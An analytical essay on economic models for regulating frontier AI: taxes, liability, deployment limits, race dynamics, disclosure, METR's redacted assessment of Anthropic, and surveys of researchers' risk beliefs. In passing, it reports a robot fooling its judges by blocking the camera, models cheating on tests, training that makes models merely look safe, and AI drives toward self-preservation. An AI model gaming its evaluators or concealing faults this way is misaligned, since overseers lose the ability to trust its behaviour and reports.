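The selfish developer from earlier sections takes half of the gain and bears one twentieth of the damage. Here it earns 10 a period and loses 2.5 if the system is harmful, so it still gains 7.5 a period from a harmful one. It therefore releases the system immediately in all four rows and never withdraws it.

In the first row, the developer releases too early and society loses 2.2. In the fourth, releasing at once is best for society, but a period later the developer keeps a system it knows to be harmful on the market, so society gets 10 instead of 19. With a tax high enough to prevent the release, society would lose the whole 19, whereas an order to withdraw the system once the harm appeared would secure all of it.

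Making the developer pay for the damage would also work in the fourth row. The developer would expect to lose 5 in the first period and gain 7 in the second, so it would release the system and withdraw it if it proved harmful. Liability would still work if the developer initially underestimated the danger, because it would see the harm before deciding whether to continue. In the first row, a developer that put the chance of harm at 3 percent would release immediately despite full liability, and nobody could undo the mistake.

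Guerreiro and his co-authors build both problems into one model. The developer ignores most of the harm to others and is more optimistic than society about its size. It can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited group first. Charging the developer for the harm that actually occurs leads to the right decisions if everyone agrees about the risks. But it fails if the developer is too optimistic, as does full liability in the first row. An optimistic developer may skip the test, or misread a worrying result because the test leaves some uncertainty.

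A tax could in principle correct for developers' optimism by charging optimists more. But the regulator can't observe what a developer believes, and optimistic developers would pretend to be pessimists to get the lower rate. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator decide whether a system needs a limited test, then use the result to approve the system or withdraw it. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a company choosing such a test for itself.

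The policy works without anyone knowing the developer's beliefs, but only because it uses the regulator's beliefs instead. The model calculates society's welfare from the regulator's estimate of the risk, so we can't use it to work out what happens when that estimate is wrong.

### A hard limit instead of a tax

A regulator may not know what a developer can find out. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for the policy that does best in the worst case, whatever the developer learns. In its model, a developer advances a technology in steps it can't reverse and learns privately along the way. At any given level of confidence, the developer wants to go further than society does.

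One of their examples, with simple numbers, shows what can go wrong. Suppose each step gains the developer 1 if the technology is harmless and loses it 1 if the technology is harmful. Society gains and loses the same amounts, except that a harmful technology also does wider damage equal to the square of the number of steps, divided by 100. A developer that is 60 percent sure the technology is harmless expects 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2 from every step, so it never stops. With the same belief, society expects

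0.2 × *l* - 0.004 × *l*²

after *l* steps. This is highest at 25 steps and negative after 50. At 1,000 steps, society expects to lose 3,800.

A tax of 0.1 per step would not stop the developer, which would still expect to gain 0.1 from each step. A tax of 0.3 would stop it, but if new information made it 70 percent sure the technology was harmless, each step would be worth 0.4 before tax and it would continue. With any tax below 1 per step, there is some level of confidence at which the developer never stops, and a tax of 1 would remove all the profit from a technology that was certainly harmless. The revenue grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the damage grows with the square of that number, so there is no limit to how badly the tax can fail.

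Koh and Sanguanmoo call the danger "weak optimism", meaning that the developer is confident enough to continue but not confident enough for society to want it to. Under a tax of this kind, the worst case is that bad news could arrive at each stage but doesn't, and its absence makes the developer just confident enough to take the next step. The developer's growing confidence is reasonable, since the lack of disasters is real evidence of safety. If that evidence raised its confidence from 60 to 75 percent, society would also want it to go further, but only to 100 steps.

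The policy with the best worst case is a fixed entry fee with no further charge per step and a hard limit on the number of steps. In the example, the formula gives a fee of 10 and a limit of 50 steps. A regulator that cared only about the technology's effects would set the limit at 25, but this one sets it higher because it also counts the fee as a gain to society.

Not charging the developer for each step lets society benefit from what the developer knows. A developer that stops before the limit must have become pessimistic, and society, being more cautious, would want it to stop too. A charge could make the developer stop when society would want it to continue. At the limit, the developer must stop regardless of what it knows. Society loses out if the developer has excellent evidence that the technology is safe, but the regulator can't distinguish that developer from a weakly optimistic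 one.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability for harm works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that the harm may become clear only in the distant future and that developers can't always pay for it. In an extension of their model, limited payments after the event reduce the problem but don't remove it. Liability therefore seems useful alongside the hard limit, but a poor replacement for it when the possible damage has no upper bound.

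### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

The hard limit suits a technology whose dangers become known only as developers advance it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also allows for learning by waiting. In its model, a developer who knows at least as much as the regulator chooses how far to scale the technology at each date and can't scale it back. Compared with society, the developer either gains more if the technology turns out well or loses less if it turns out badly.

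One proposal is for the regulator to work out how far it would scale the technology if it were the developer, given the evidence so far, and forbid the developer to go further. The limit for the next period depends on what people learn in this one. The developer may go more slowly, and the proposal includes no taxes or fees.

In the two-period example with an irreversible release, this rule gives different instructions depending on how people learn:

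| What reveals the harm | Limit in the first period | Limit in the second period | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, in 80 percent of cases | No release | Everyone, unless harm has appeared | 12.2 |
| Any release to at least 5 percent of users | 5 percent | Everyone, or 5 percent if harm has appeared | 13.8 |
| Release, in proportion to its size | 78 percent | Everyone, or 78 percent if harm has appeared | 10.4 |

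The selfish developer always goes up to the limit, and society still gets the full value. The rule leads to delay under the conditions that Acemoglu and Lensman assume and to a large early release under those that Gans assumes. A regulator can therefore adopt it without taking a side in advance, but still has to know which row applies.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well under this limit as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly. This holds whatever else the developer learns and, within the model's assumptions, however its preferences differ from society's. If the developer goes more slowly than it has to, it has seen bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping later. Society has more to fear from a harmful technology, so it benefits from that caution even more than the developer does.

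Other policies offer the same guarantee, but when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the plain speed limit is the only one that the regulator would always have reason to keep. If the regulator also paid the developer a small subsidy for each step up to the limit, society would do just as well in the worst case. But the regulator would later be tempted to cancel the subsidy, because without it a developer with private bad news might stop instead of continuing for the money. A developer that foresaw this could change its behaviour now to influence the later policy.

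Going slowly can give researchers time to invent safeguards as well as to learn how harmful AI is. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the speed limit keeps its advantages even if a harmful technology can become safe over time, as long as larger systems are no easier to fix than smaller ones.

They consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a lot by building them. This is some evidence for learning by doing, but building those systems may still have been an unwise gamble. By their own account of weak optimism, several years without a disaster should make us more confident but might not justify the next step.

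### Rivals and slow regulators

None of these models includes developers competing for a lead. Gans models no companies, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's two models each have only one developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument for leaving developers alone below the limit depends on a worried developer slowing down voluntarily. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it may go right up to the limit despite bad news, and society then benefits much less from what the developer knows.

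Rivalry can also make developers or countries too slow, because, as with safety research, each would rather somebody else produced the knowledge. With the reversible system that has a 50 percent chance of harm, whoever releases it first expects to lose 5 in the first period and gain 10 in the second. Anyone who waits and copies a successful release gets the 10 without the loss. If nobody goes first, they all get nothing. Gans acknowledges that countries may learn too little for this reason. For a valuable product, the race for the lead probably outweighs the incentive to wait, but a government that wants a risky trial of AI in schools may have to pay for it.

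The models also assume that harm is easy to recognise. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster is unmistakable, and in Gans's main model, a warning is never a false alarm. There is no such signal when workers slowly lose their skills, so years without reported harm could just mean that nobody has measured the right thing.

Withdrawing a system also requires something to replace it. Gans warns that if developers all pursue one design, it may be so far ahead of the alternatives by the time its harms appear that nobody can switch. He suggests funding neglected designs in advance, which would make later withdrawal more realistic.

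Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper starts with a regulator that learns nothing, to approximate a short run in which companies learn faster than governments. The regulator's first guess then fixes the limit, even if the technology turns out to be wonderful. A regulator that does learn can move the limit, so its expertise determines how much a safe technology is delayed. The guarantee in the later paper has the same weakness, since direct control of a technology is worth little to a regulator that doesn't understand it.

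Slow regulators weaken the case for both policies. If nobody studies the system during a delay, waiting is worth 5 in the original example instead of 12.2. If the regulator needs a whole period to act on evidence of harm, the value of a reversible release by the selfish developer falls from 19 to 10, the same as if nobody could withdraw the system.

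## On which other policies do the two diagnoses disagree?

Regulators could react faster if developers published what their models can do. Someone who blames AI risk on ignorance should welcome this, because a test result that alarms one company may alarm the others too. But rivals would also learn from the result who is ahead. Someone who blames the race between developers has to consider how rivals would respond, and formal models of the race make opposite predictions about that.

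### Should rivals know how far a developer has got?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the race model that Bova and colleagues later used to study windfall clauses. As before, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety is its chance of avoiding disaster. Armstrong and colleagues drew the teams' capabilities at random and varied what the teams knew about them.

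By their formulas, the chance of disaster is as follows when capabilities range from 0 to 2 and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

Suppose one of two ignorant teams lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9. It wins about 55 races in 100 instead of 50, but a tenth of those wins end in disaster, so it has fewer than 50 good outcomes and would have done better if it had kept its safety at 1. A team that knows everyone's capability, however, can work out exactly how much safety it has to give up. If the runner-up is only 0.1 behind, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.1, so a close race is extremely dangerous.

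More knowledge sometimes lowers the risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5 and a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster, two teams face a 78 percent risk of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and 67 percent when each knows both. Knowing neither capability is still the safest, at 50 percent.

The teams in this model are ignorant only of their place in the race. They all know exactly how dangerous a given safety level is, so the result is no reason to keep developers ignorant of the danger.

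Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their main model, two firms can see each other's progress and may pace themselves to match advances in safety. In an extension, each firm keeps its newest model hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then race unseen for that long, and it keeps its lead even if its rival starts racing on finding out.

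The more dangerous racing is, the longer progress can stay hidden without making a slow pace unsustainable. Suppose a year at full speed multiplies a firm's profits by about seven if its rival stands still, but raises them by only 5 percent if the rival keeps up. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed and that the firms discount profits at 10 percent a year. If racing carries a 5 percent annual risk of disaster, then under Fudenberg and Koh's formula the firms can keep to a slow pace only when progress stays hidden for less than about three and a half months. At a 10 percent annual risk, the limit is about nine months. Below 2.5 percent, the firms won't keep to a slow pace, however briefly progress stays hidden.

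The two models disagree because they let competitors use their knowledge in different ways. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and then the race is over, so no team can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do both for as long as they survive. Openness about progress therefore seems most useful while developers still have time to respond to one another, and most dangerous at the very end of a race.

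A windfall clause would make that sprint less dangerous. If two teams that know everything saw a rival's victory as only half as bad as a disaster, the risk in the table would fall from 42 to 23 percent. Bova and colleagues found that companies rarely want to leave such a clause once they learn one another's capabilities.

### Should developers publish their methods?

A developer can reveal how capable its AI system is without revealing how it built the system. In Gan's model of three racing developers, full openness means publishing every capability finding at once, which gives rivals the capability itself. Nobody can then get ahead, so the race ends.

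Publication also makes each developer act as if it counted the whole danger. A developer that keeps its findings private gets the full benefit of its extra research but counts only a third of the danger it adds. When all three developers share their findings, one developer's extra research moves the common frontier only a third as far, so its benefit also shrinks to a third. Removing only the contest leaves developers spending 0.33 percent of their computing power on capability research. Immediate publication lowers this to 0.06 percent, the same as under a common rule on pace. The free riding that leaves the world with too little safety research is useful here because it discourages capability research.

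However, Gan assumes that three developers who pool their findings advance no faster than one working alone with the same share of its computing power. Real developers would save time by not repeating one another's work, so publication might speed them up even if it weakened their incentive to race.

Publishing methods also looks much worse to someone who blames ignorance. More companies could then build the same system, and the most optimistic of them would decide whether anyone released it.

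### What Anthropic let METR publish

Anthropic had to decide what to reveal in 2026, when it let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, study how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks on the study, examined internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

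According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on evidence it had to leave out.

Anthropic's reason makes sense if publishing its methods would speed up the race, the effect that Gan's model leaves out. But a selfish company would also want to keep those methods from its competitors, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from the redactions. Rivals still learned that Anthropic was accelerating. Fudenberg and Koh, who mention METR as an example of an evaluator that could make hidden progress visible, would expect this knowledge to help firms pace themselves. In Armstrong's model, it could make a close race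 more dangerous.

The redactions have a clearer cost if the problem is ignorance. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't choose between interpretations of evidence they haven't seen. But the conclusion alone seems to have changed some minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that it "updated many towards shorter timelines". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

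METR's access also showed how much a company's own disclosure can leave out. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version had less reason than Anthropic to suspect that the models had crossed it.

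### Can safety research make things worse?

Better safeguards can't harm society if the developer is well informed and public-spirited, because it will build a system only once it is safe enough to be worth having. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that a selfish developer may build much sooner. They describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for everyone else.

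The running example has such a valley. The developer gains 10 and would lose 50 in a disaster, while society gains 20 and would lose 1,000. The developer knows the odds and has no rivals.

| Chance of disaster | Developer expects from building | Developer's choice | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | -5 | Holds back | 0 |
| 19 percent | 0.5 | Builds | -170 |
| 10 percent | 5 | Builds | -80 |
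| 1 percent | 9.5 | Builds | 10 |

At a 30 percent risk, the system is too dangerous for even its selfish developer to build. Research that cuts the risk to 10 percent leaves society 80 worse off, because the developer then builds it. The valley runs from 20 percent down to 2 percent, and the release is worthwhile for society only if research gets the risk below 2 percent.

A public-spirited developer can fall into the valley by mistake. Suppose it always estimates the risk at a tenth of its true size. When the true risk is 30 percent, it estimates 3 percent and expects society to lose 10 if it builds, so it holds back. When research lowers the true risk to 10 percent, it estimates 1 percent and expects society to gain 10, so it builds, and society's expected outcome is again -80. An accurate test of the risk would stop this developer but not the selfish one.

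The argument is weaker when developers would build anyway. If competition has already pushed a developer into building at a 30 percent risk, cutting the risk to 10 percent improves society's result from -280 to -80. Gan's developers are in this position. If safety research became twice as productive, the chance of catastrophe in that model would fall from 75 to 32 percent if developers kept their old pace. They speed up in response, which raises it to 44 percent, but the research still does far more good than harm. The dangerous valley therefore matters mainly for systems that developers would otherwise not build.

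Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, and windfall clauses that reduce what the developer gains from it. In the example, a clause would have to take 90 percent of the gain to close the valley, assuming the developer placed no value on the donations. The developer would then weigh a gain of 1 against a loss of 50, the same ratio as society's 20 to 1,000. They also propose restricting access to the largest computing clusters and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that reckless groups can't steal and run a dangerous model. They don't conclude that anyone should stop funding safety research.

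Safety research can also leave people more ignorant. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled the people judging it by putting its hand between the object and the camera. Training can similarly make a language model look safe. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023 without using the available techniques to prevent its blatant misbehaviour. The episode alerted many people to the problem and did little harm, whereas techniques that hid the problem might not have worked on more capable models.

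Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, objects more broadly to alignment work that companies will pay for anyway, which he calls "market-supplied safety". He argues that it brings forward capabilities that will be dangerous even if developers keep control of their models. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped start a race among developers.

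Nielsen's history is a good reason for governments and charities to be selective about the research they support. Guest and colleagues likewise advise them to favour research that reduces large risks a lot relative to the usefulness it adds, since companies already have a strong incentive to make their models more useful. But the history is a much weaker reason to abandon alignment, because once a race is under way, developers who lack good safeguards may release less safe models.

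### Should there be fewer developers?

Restricting access to computing power would leave fewer companies able to build the most capable models, which should help if the race for the lead is the main problem. Gan finds a 53 percent chance of catastrophe with two racing developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. With each additional developer, the others have one more rival to take the prize from, and every developer takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates.

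These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't change the total danger at a given pace. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as their number grows, but in Gan's calculations total risk still rises with the number of developers, up to five.

In the table from Armstrong's model, the risk is also lower with two teams than with five, whatever the teams know. But Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 6 and a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster, the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

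Someone who blames ignorance has a better reason to want several developers than someone who blames bad incentives, because different developers may make different discoveries. If each of three developers had an independent 20 percent chance of finding a needed safeguard, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one found it. The others would benefit only if the discoverer shared it.

Several developers can also correct one another's mistakes, but only if none of them can release a system alone. In the earlier example, each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful system for a safe one, so three developers that can each act alone are more dangerous than one. If two of the three must approve a release, the chance of a harmful one falls to 2.8 percent. Under the ignorance diagnosis, it is therefore better to have many independent judges but few developers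 who can release a system alone.

But bad incentives make competitors poor judges of each other's systems. A developer that wants to win has a reason to reject a rival's safe system, and two developers might agree to approve each other's dangerous ones. Universities, government institutes and outside evaluators could provide independent opinions without competing to build the systems themselves.

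Governments might also make the race less intense without reducing the number of developers. Gan finds that if arriving early mattered half as much, the chance of catastrophe with three developers would be 49 percent, slightly lower than with two developers under the original conditions. Halving the prize's share of what the developers have at stake has about the same effect. Rules that made it easy for customers to switch to a later and better model might therefore both make the race less intense and encourage competition.

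This would avoid giving the remaining developers more power, which is a serious drawback of having fewer of them. Guest and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off when they propose limits on computing power. Nielsen would judge safety work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions elsewhere in society. A merger of the leading developers would fail his test even if it ended the race.

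### Policies that help under either diagnosis

A licence with a veto can help whether the developer is selfish or mistaken, because the developer no longer makes the final decision. It also removes most of the risk from safety research. When research lowers the risk of the system in the example to 10 percent, the licensor refuses it and society gets 0 instead of -80. When further research lowers the risk to 1 percent, the licensor approves it and society gains 10. But the licensor needs to know the odds, so it should consult several examiners who use different methods and don't compete with the developer.

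Governments could also give an outside evaluator continuous access to each developer's unreleased models. The evaluator would promptly publish how capable and dangerous the models were, but would disclose the methods used to build them only to the regulator. Developers that had underestimated the danger could learn from the results, and developers that wanted to go slowly could see whether their rivals were doing the same. Because such reports could intensify a close race, they would work best alongside a limit on the pace of development.

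Funding for safeguards that are cheap to install also helps in both cases, because a well-meaning developer may not know how to make its system safe, and a selfish one may know how but find it too expensive. If the developer would otherwise leave a system alone, the funding has to come with the veto, or a partial success could lead into the valley.

Protecting model weights from theft reduces the number of people who can release a dangerous model. A thief might release it for profit or because they sincerely believed it was safe, and good security would prevent the release in either case. It would not stop the company that trained the model from releasing it.

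## What evidence would tell the two diagnoses apart, and what does it show so far?

Some policies help whichever diagnosis is right. But whether developers should publish their methods, and how many developers there should be, depend on which of the developers in the running example the real ones resemble. We can't tell this from how fast developers move, because in Gan's model mistaken developers with no competition go just as fast as informed developers competing for the lead.

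Four other kinds of evidence might help. The table shows how each of the three developers would respond.

| Test | (a) Selfish, informed | (b) Public-spirited, mistaken | (c) Selfish, mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it believe? | The system is dangerous | The system is almost safe | The system is almost safe |
| How does it treat its own money and safety? | Takes precautions | Takes none | Takes none |
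| What does it do when it learns of a danger? | It already knew, so it carries on | Stops | Carries on, unless its own losses are too large |
| Does it want everyone to slow down? | Yes, if the danger to itself is large enough | Sees no need | Sees no need |

The first two tests show only what a developer believes, so they can't tell (b) from (c). The third test can, because only (b) stops when it learns the truth.

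### Do the people building AI think it is dangerous?

A developer's beliefs can tell us something even if we don't know the true probability of disaster. In the running example, a public-spirited developer builds only if it thinks the probability is below 2 percent. A developer that thinks the probability is 10 percent and builds anyway can't be (b), even if the true figure is 1 percent. The 2 percent is invented, but a similar argument works with real numbers. Someone who cares about everyone and thinks the probability is 10 percent should build only if the gain is worth more than a tenth of what the disaster would destroy. If waiting would make the system safer, only the gain from having it sooner counts, so the condition is even harder to meet.

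In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The audience at that event, at Harvard, answered a slightly different version of the question before the event started and gave a mean of 50.5 percent. The gap suggests that the results depend heavily on who chooses to answer.

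The wording may matter too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it.

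An open-ended question gave very different results. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent) came up more often. The share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities.

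The two surveys don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can think extinction is possible and worry more about something else. But a 5 percent chance that everybody dies means about 400 million expected deaths, and someone who took that number literally would probably not name misinformation as their main worry. Either the two surveys reached different people or many researchers give probabilities that don't reflect how worried they are.

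#### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Severin Field looked for ignorance more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking 111 AI experts what they believed about AI risk and how well they knew some ideas from safety research. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Only 21 percent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation.

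People who knew the safety literature worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15 percent thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for the ignorance diagnosis is thin. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only -0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And 51 percent of the experts expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of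 them had met the idea without knowing its name.

Field also tested whether information would shift experts' beliefs. Each expert read a short passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and their beliefs barely changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result is some evidence against the idea that a well-written pamphlet would fix the problem. About a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, and fewer than 20 participants worked in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about frontier developers.

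#### What developers write about their own models

Developers who share a model on the website Hugging Face can attach a model card, a document describing what the model does and what could go wrong. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected about 460,000 of these cards in July 2024 and compared the risks developers named with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and 869 incidents, mostly from news reports.

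| Kind of harm | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic output and technical failures | 81 percent | about 40 percent | 51 percent |
| Malicious use | 4 percent | 17 percent | 22 percent |
| Misinformation | 10 percent | 6 percent | 13 percent |
| Privacy and security | 3 percent | 12 percent | 8 percent |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 percent | 7 percent | 2 percent |
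| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2 percent | 18 percent | 4 percent |

Developers mostly described faults they could see in the model itself and paid little attention to what people might do with it. Fraud, manipulation and other malicious uses made up more than a fifth of the incidents but only 4 percent of the risks that developers mentioned. This gap looks like ignorance. Researchers also overlooked some risks, especially misinformation, so the developers weren't simply failing to read what experts already knew.

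But a developer also has a reason not to advertise that its model is good for fraud. Only 14 percent of the cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections were the unfilled template. About 2 percent of all the cards named an actual risk. A developer who leaves the template blank may not know the risks, or may have no reason to find out. Most of these developers are also far from the frontier, so we can't use their cards to judge OpenAI or Anthropic.

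#### What frontier developers say

The heads of frontier AI developers have said for years that their work is dangerous. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement, reported by Time, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that we were "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026).

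Their researchers have gone further. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote that the people who make AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity within this decade, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

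If people like Nanda mean what they say, they don't resemble developer (b). But Coxon also warned that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence, according to *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026). Somebody who can state the odds but hasn't absorbed them is still partly ignorant.

Insiders also disagree with one another. In a 2023 post, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the problem of aligning AI "ridiculously overblown" (included in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*). In September 2026 Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and wasn't sure (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)). Pessimism seems to have spread. *AI researchers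 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

#### Reasons to exaggerate

All this assumes developers are telling the truth. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, lists several reasons to doubt it in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Fear of AI can persuade governments to regulate a company's competitors, including those that give their models away. It can also excite investors, who infer that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be valuable. It also attracts attention and lets a company present itself as the safe alternative.

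Amodei's critics have some material to work with. Quartz thought that his January essay also read as a "positioning statement". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. This would protect Anthropic's business as well as anyone's safety. (Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on models with openly available weights.)

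But Ng's explanation doesn't fit everybody. AI Impacts quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. That was four years before he co-founded Anthropic, so he can't have been addressing its investors. And Coxon gave up a job to deliver his warning.

Ng accepts that it is hard to guess anyone's motives, and his best point doesn't require dishonesty. He has seen people give a mild warning, get praised for it and become more alarmist over time. This is the opposite of Bénabou's denial, because the incentive makes people believe in a danger. If Ng is right about frontier developers, they may think the danger is smaller than they claim, and it may really be smaller. They would then be less reckless than they sound, and neither diagnosis would be needed.

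### Do insiders protect themselves?

A better test would look at choices people make for themselves, where they gain nothing by impressing investors or lawmakers. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, the economists Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) ran this kind of test on the bankers behind the 2008 financial crisis. Many people believed that these bankers had seen the housing crash coming and kept selling mortgage securities because it was profitable, so the economists checked what the bankers had done with their own homes.

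Cheng and colleagues took 400 mid-level managers in mortgage finance from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in January 2006. These were people such as traders and vice-presidents, whose job was to understand what mortgage securities were worth. For comparison, they chose 400 analysts who followed large companies outside housebuilding, and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar financial firms and, like the managers, earned more during the boom. The lawyers matched the managers in age and location.

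Public records showed when each person bought and sold homes between 2000 and 2010. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, so a manager who expected a crash had a strong reason to sell, or at least not to buy another. Neither choice would have affected the manager's bonus. The gap in purchases during the boom was widest in 2005.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Mortgage managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
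|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

The managers were buying when they should have been selling. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. They made 3.7 more than the lawyers, but that gap could be due to chance. The gap between the managers and the analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York.

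The managers also lost money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's trades with keeping the homes they had owned in 2000. By the end of 2010, trading had cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it had cost the analysts. Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than managers at firms that bought them, although the sellers were most suspected of knowing the truth.

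Even managers who wanted to spend their large bonuses on nicer houses would have bought cheaper homes relative to their income if they had known that the boom would end, because they would have expected the bonuses to end too. Cheng and colleagues found no sign of this. On average the managers paid 3.2 times their income for a home before the boom and 3.4 times during it. They also sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom within a few years, often after losing their jobs.

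The study has some gaps. A manager might have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show, although this was difficult and expensive at the time. The managers were not chief executives. Their choices about their own homes are evidence of what they thought about house prices in general, but not about loans to people with poor credit. Lawsuits later turned up e-mails in which people who issued mortgage securities called them garbage. A banker could know that a particular loan was terrible and still not expect prices to fall nationwide.

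AI developers might be in the same position. An engineer who has watched a model cheat on a test knows the product has a serious fault, but may not have concluded that such models could endanger everyone.

Cigarette makers are a clearer case of an industry that knew about the problem. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, an American tobacco company, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 its chief executive and six others from the industry told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. More research into addiction would have done little to change these companies' behaviour, because they already had the information. In the mortgage case, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues doubt that changing how firms pay people would be enough to prevent another crisis.

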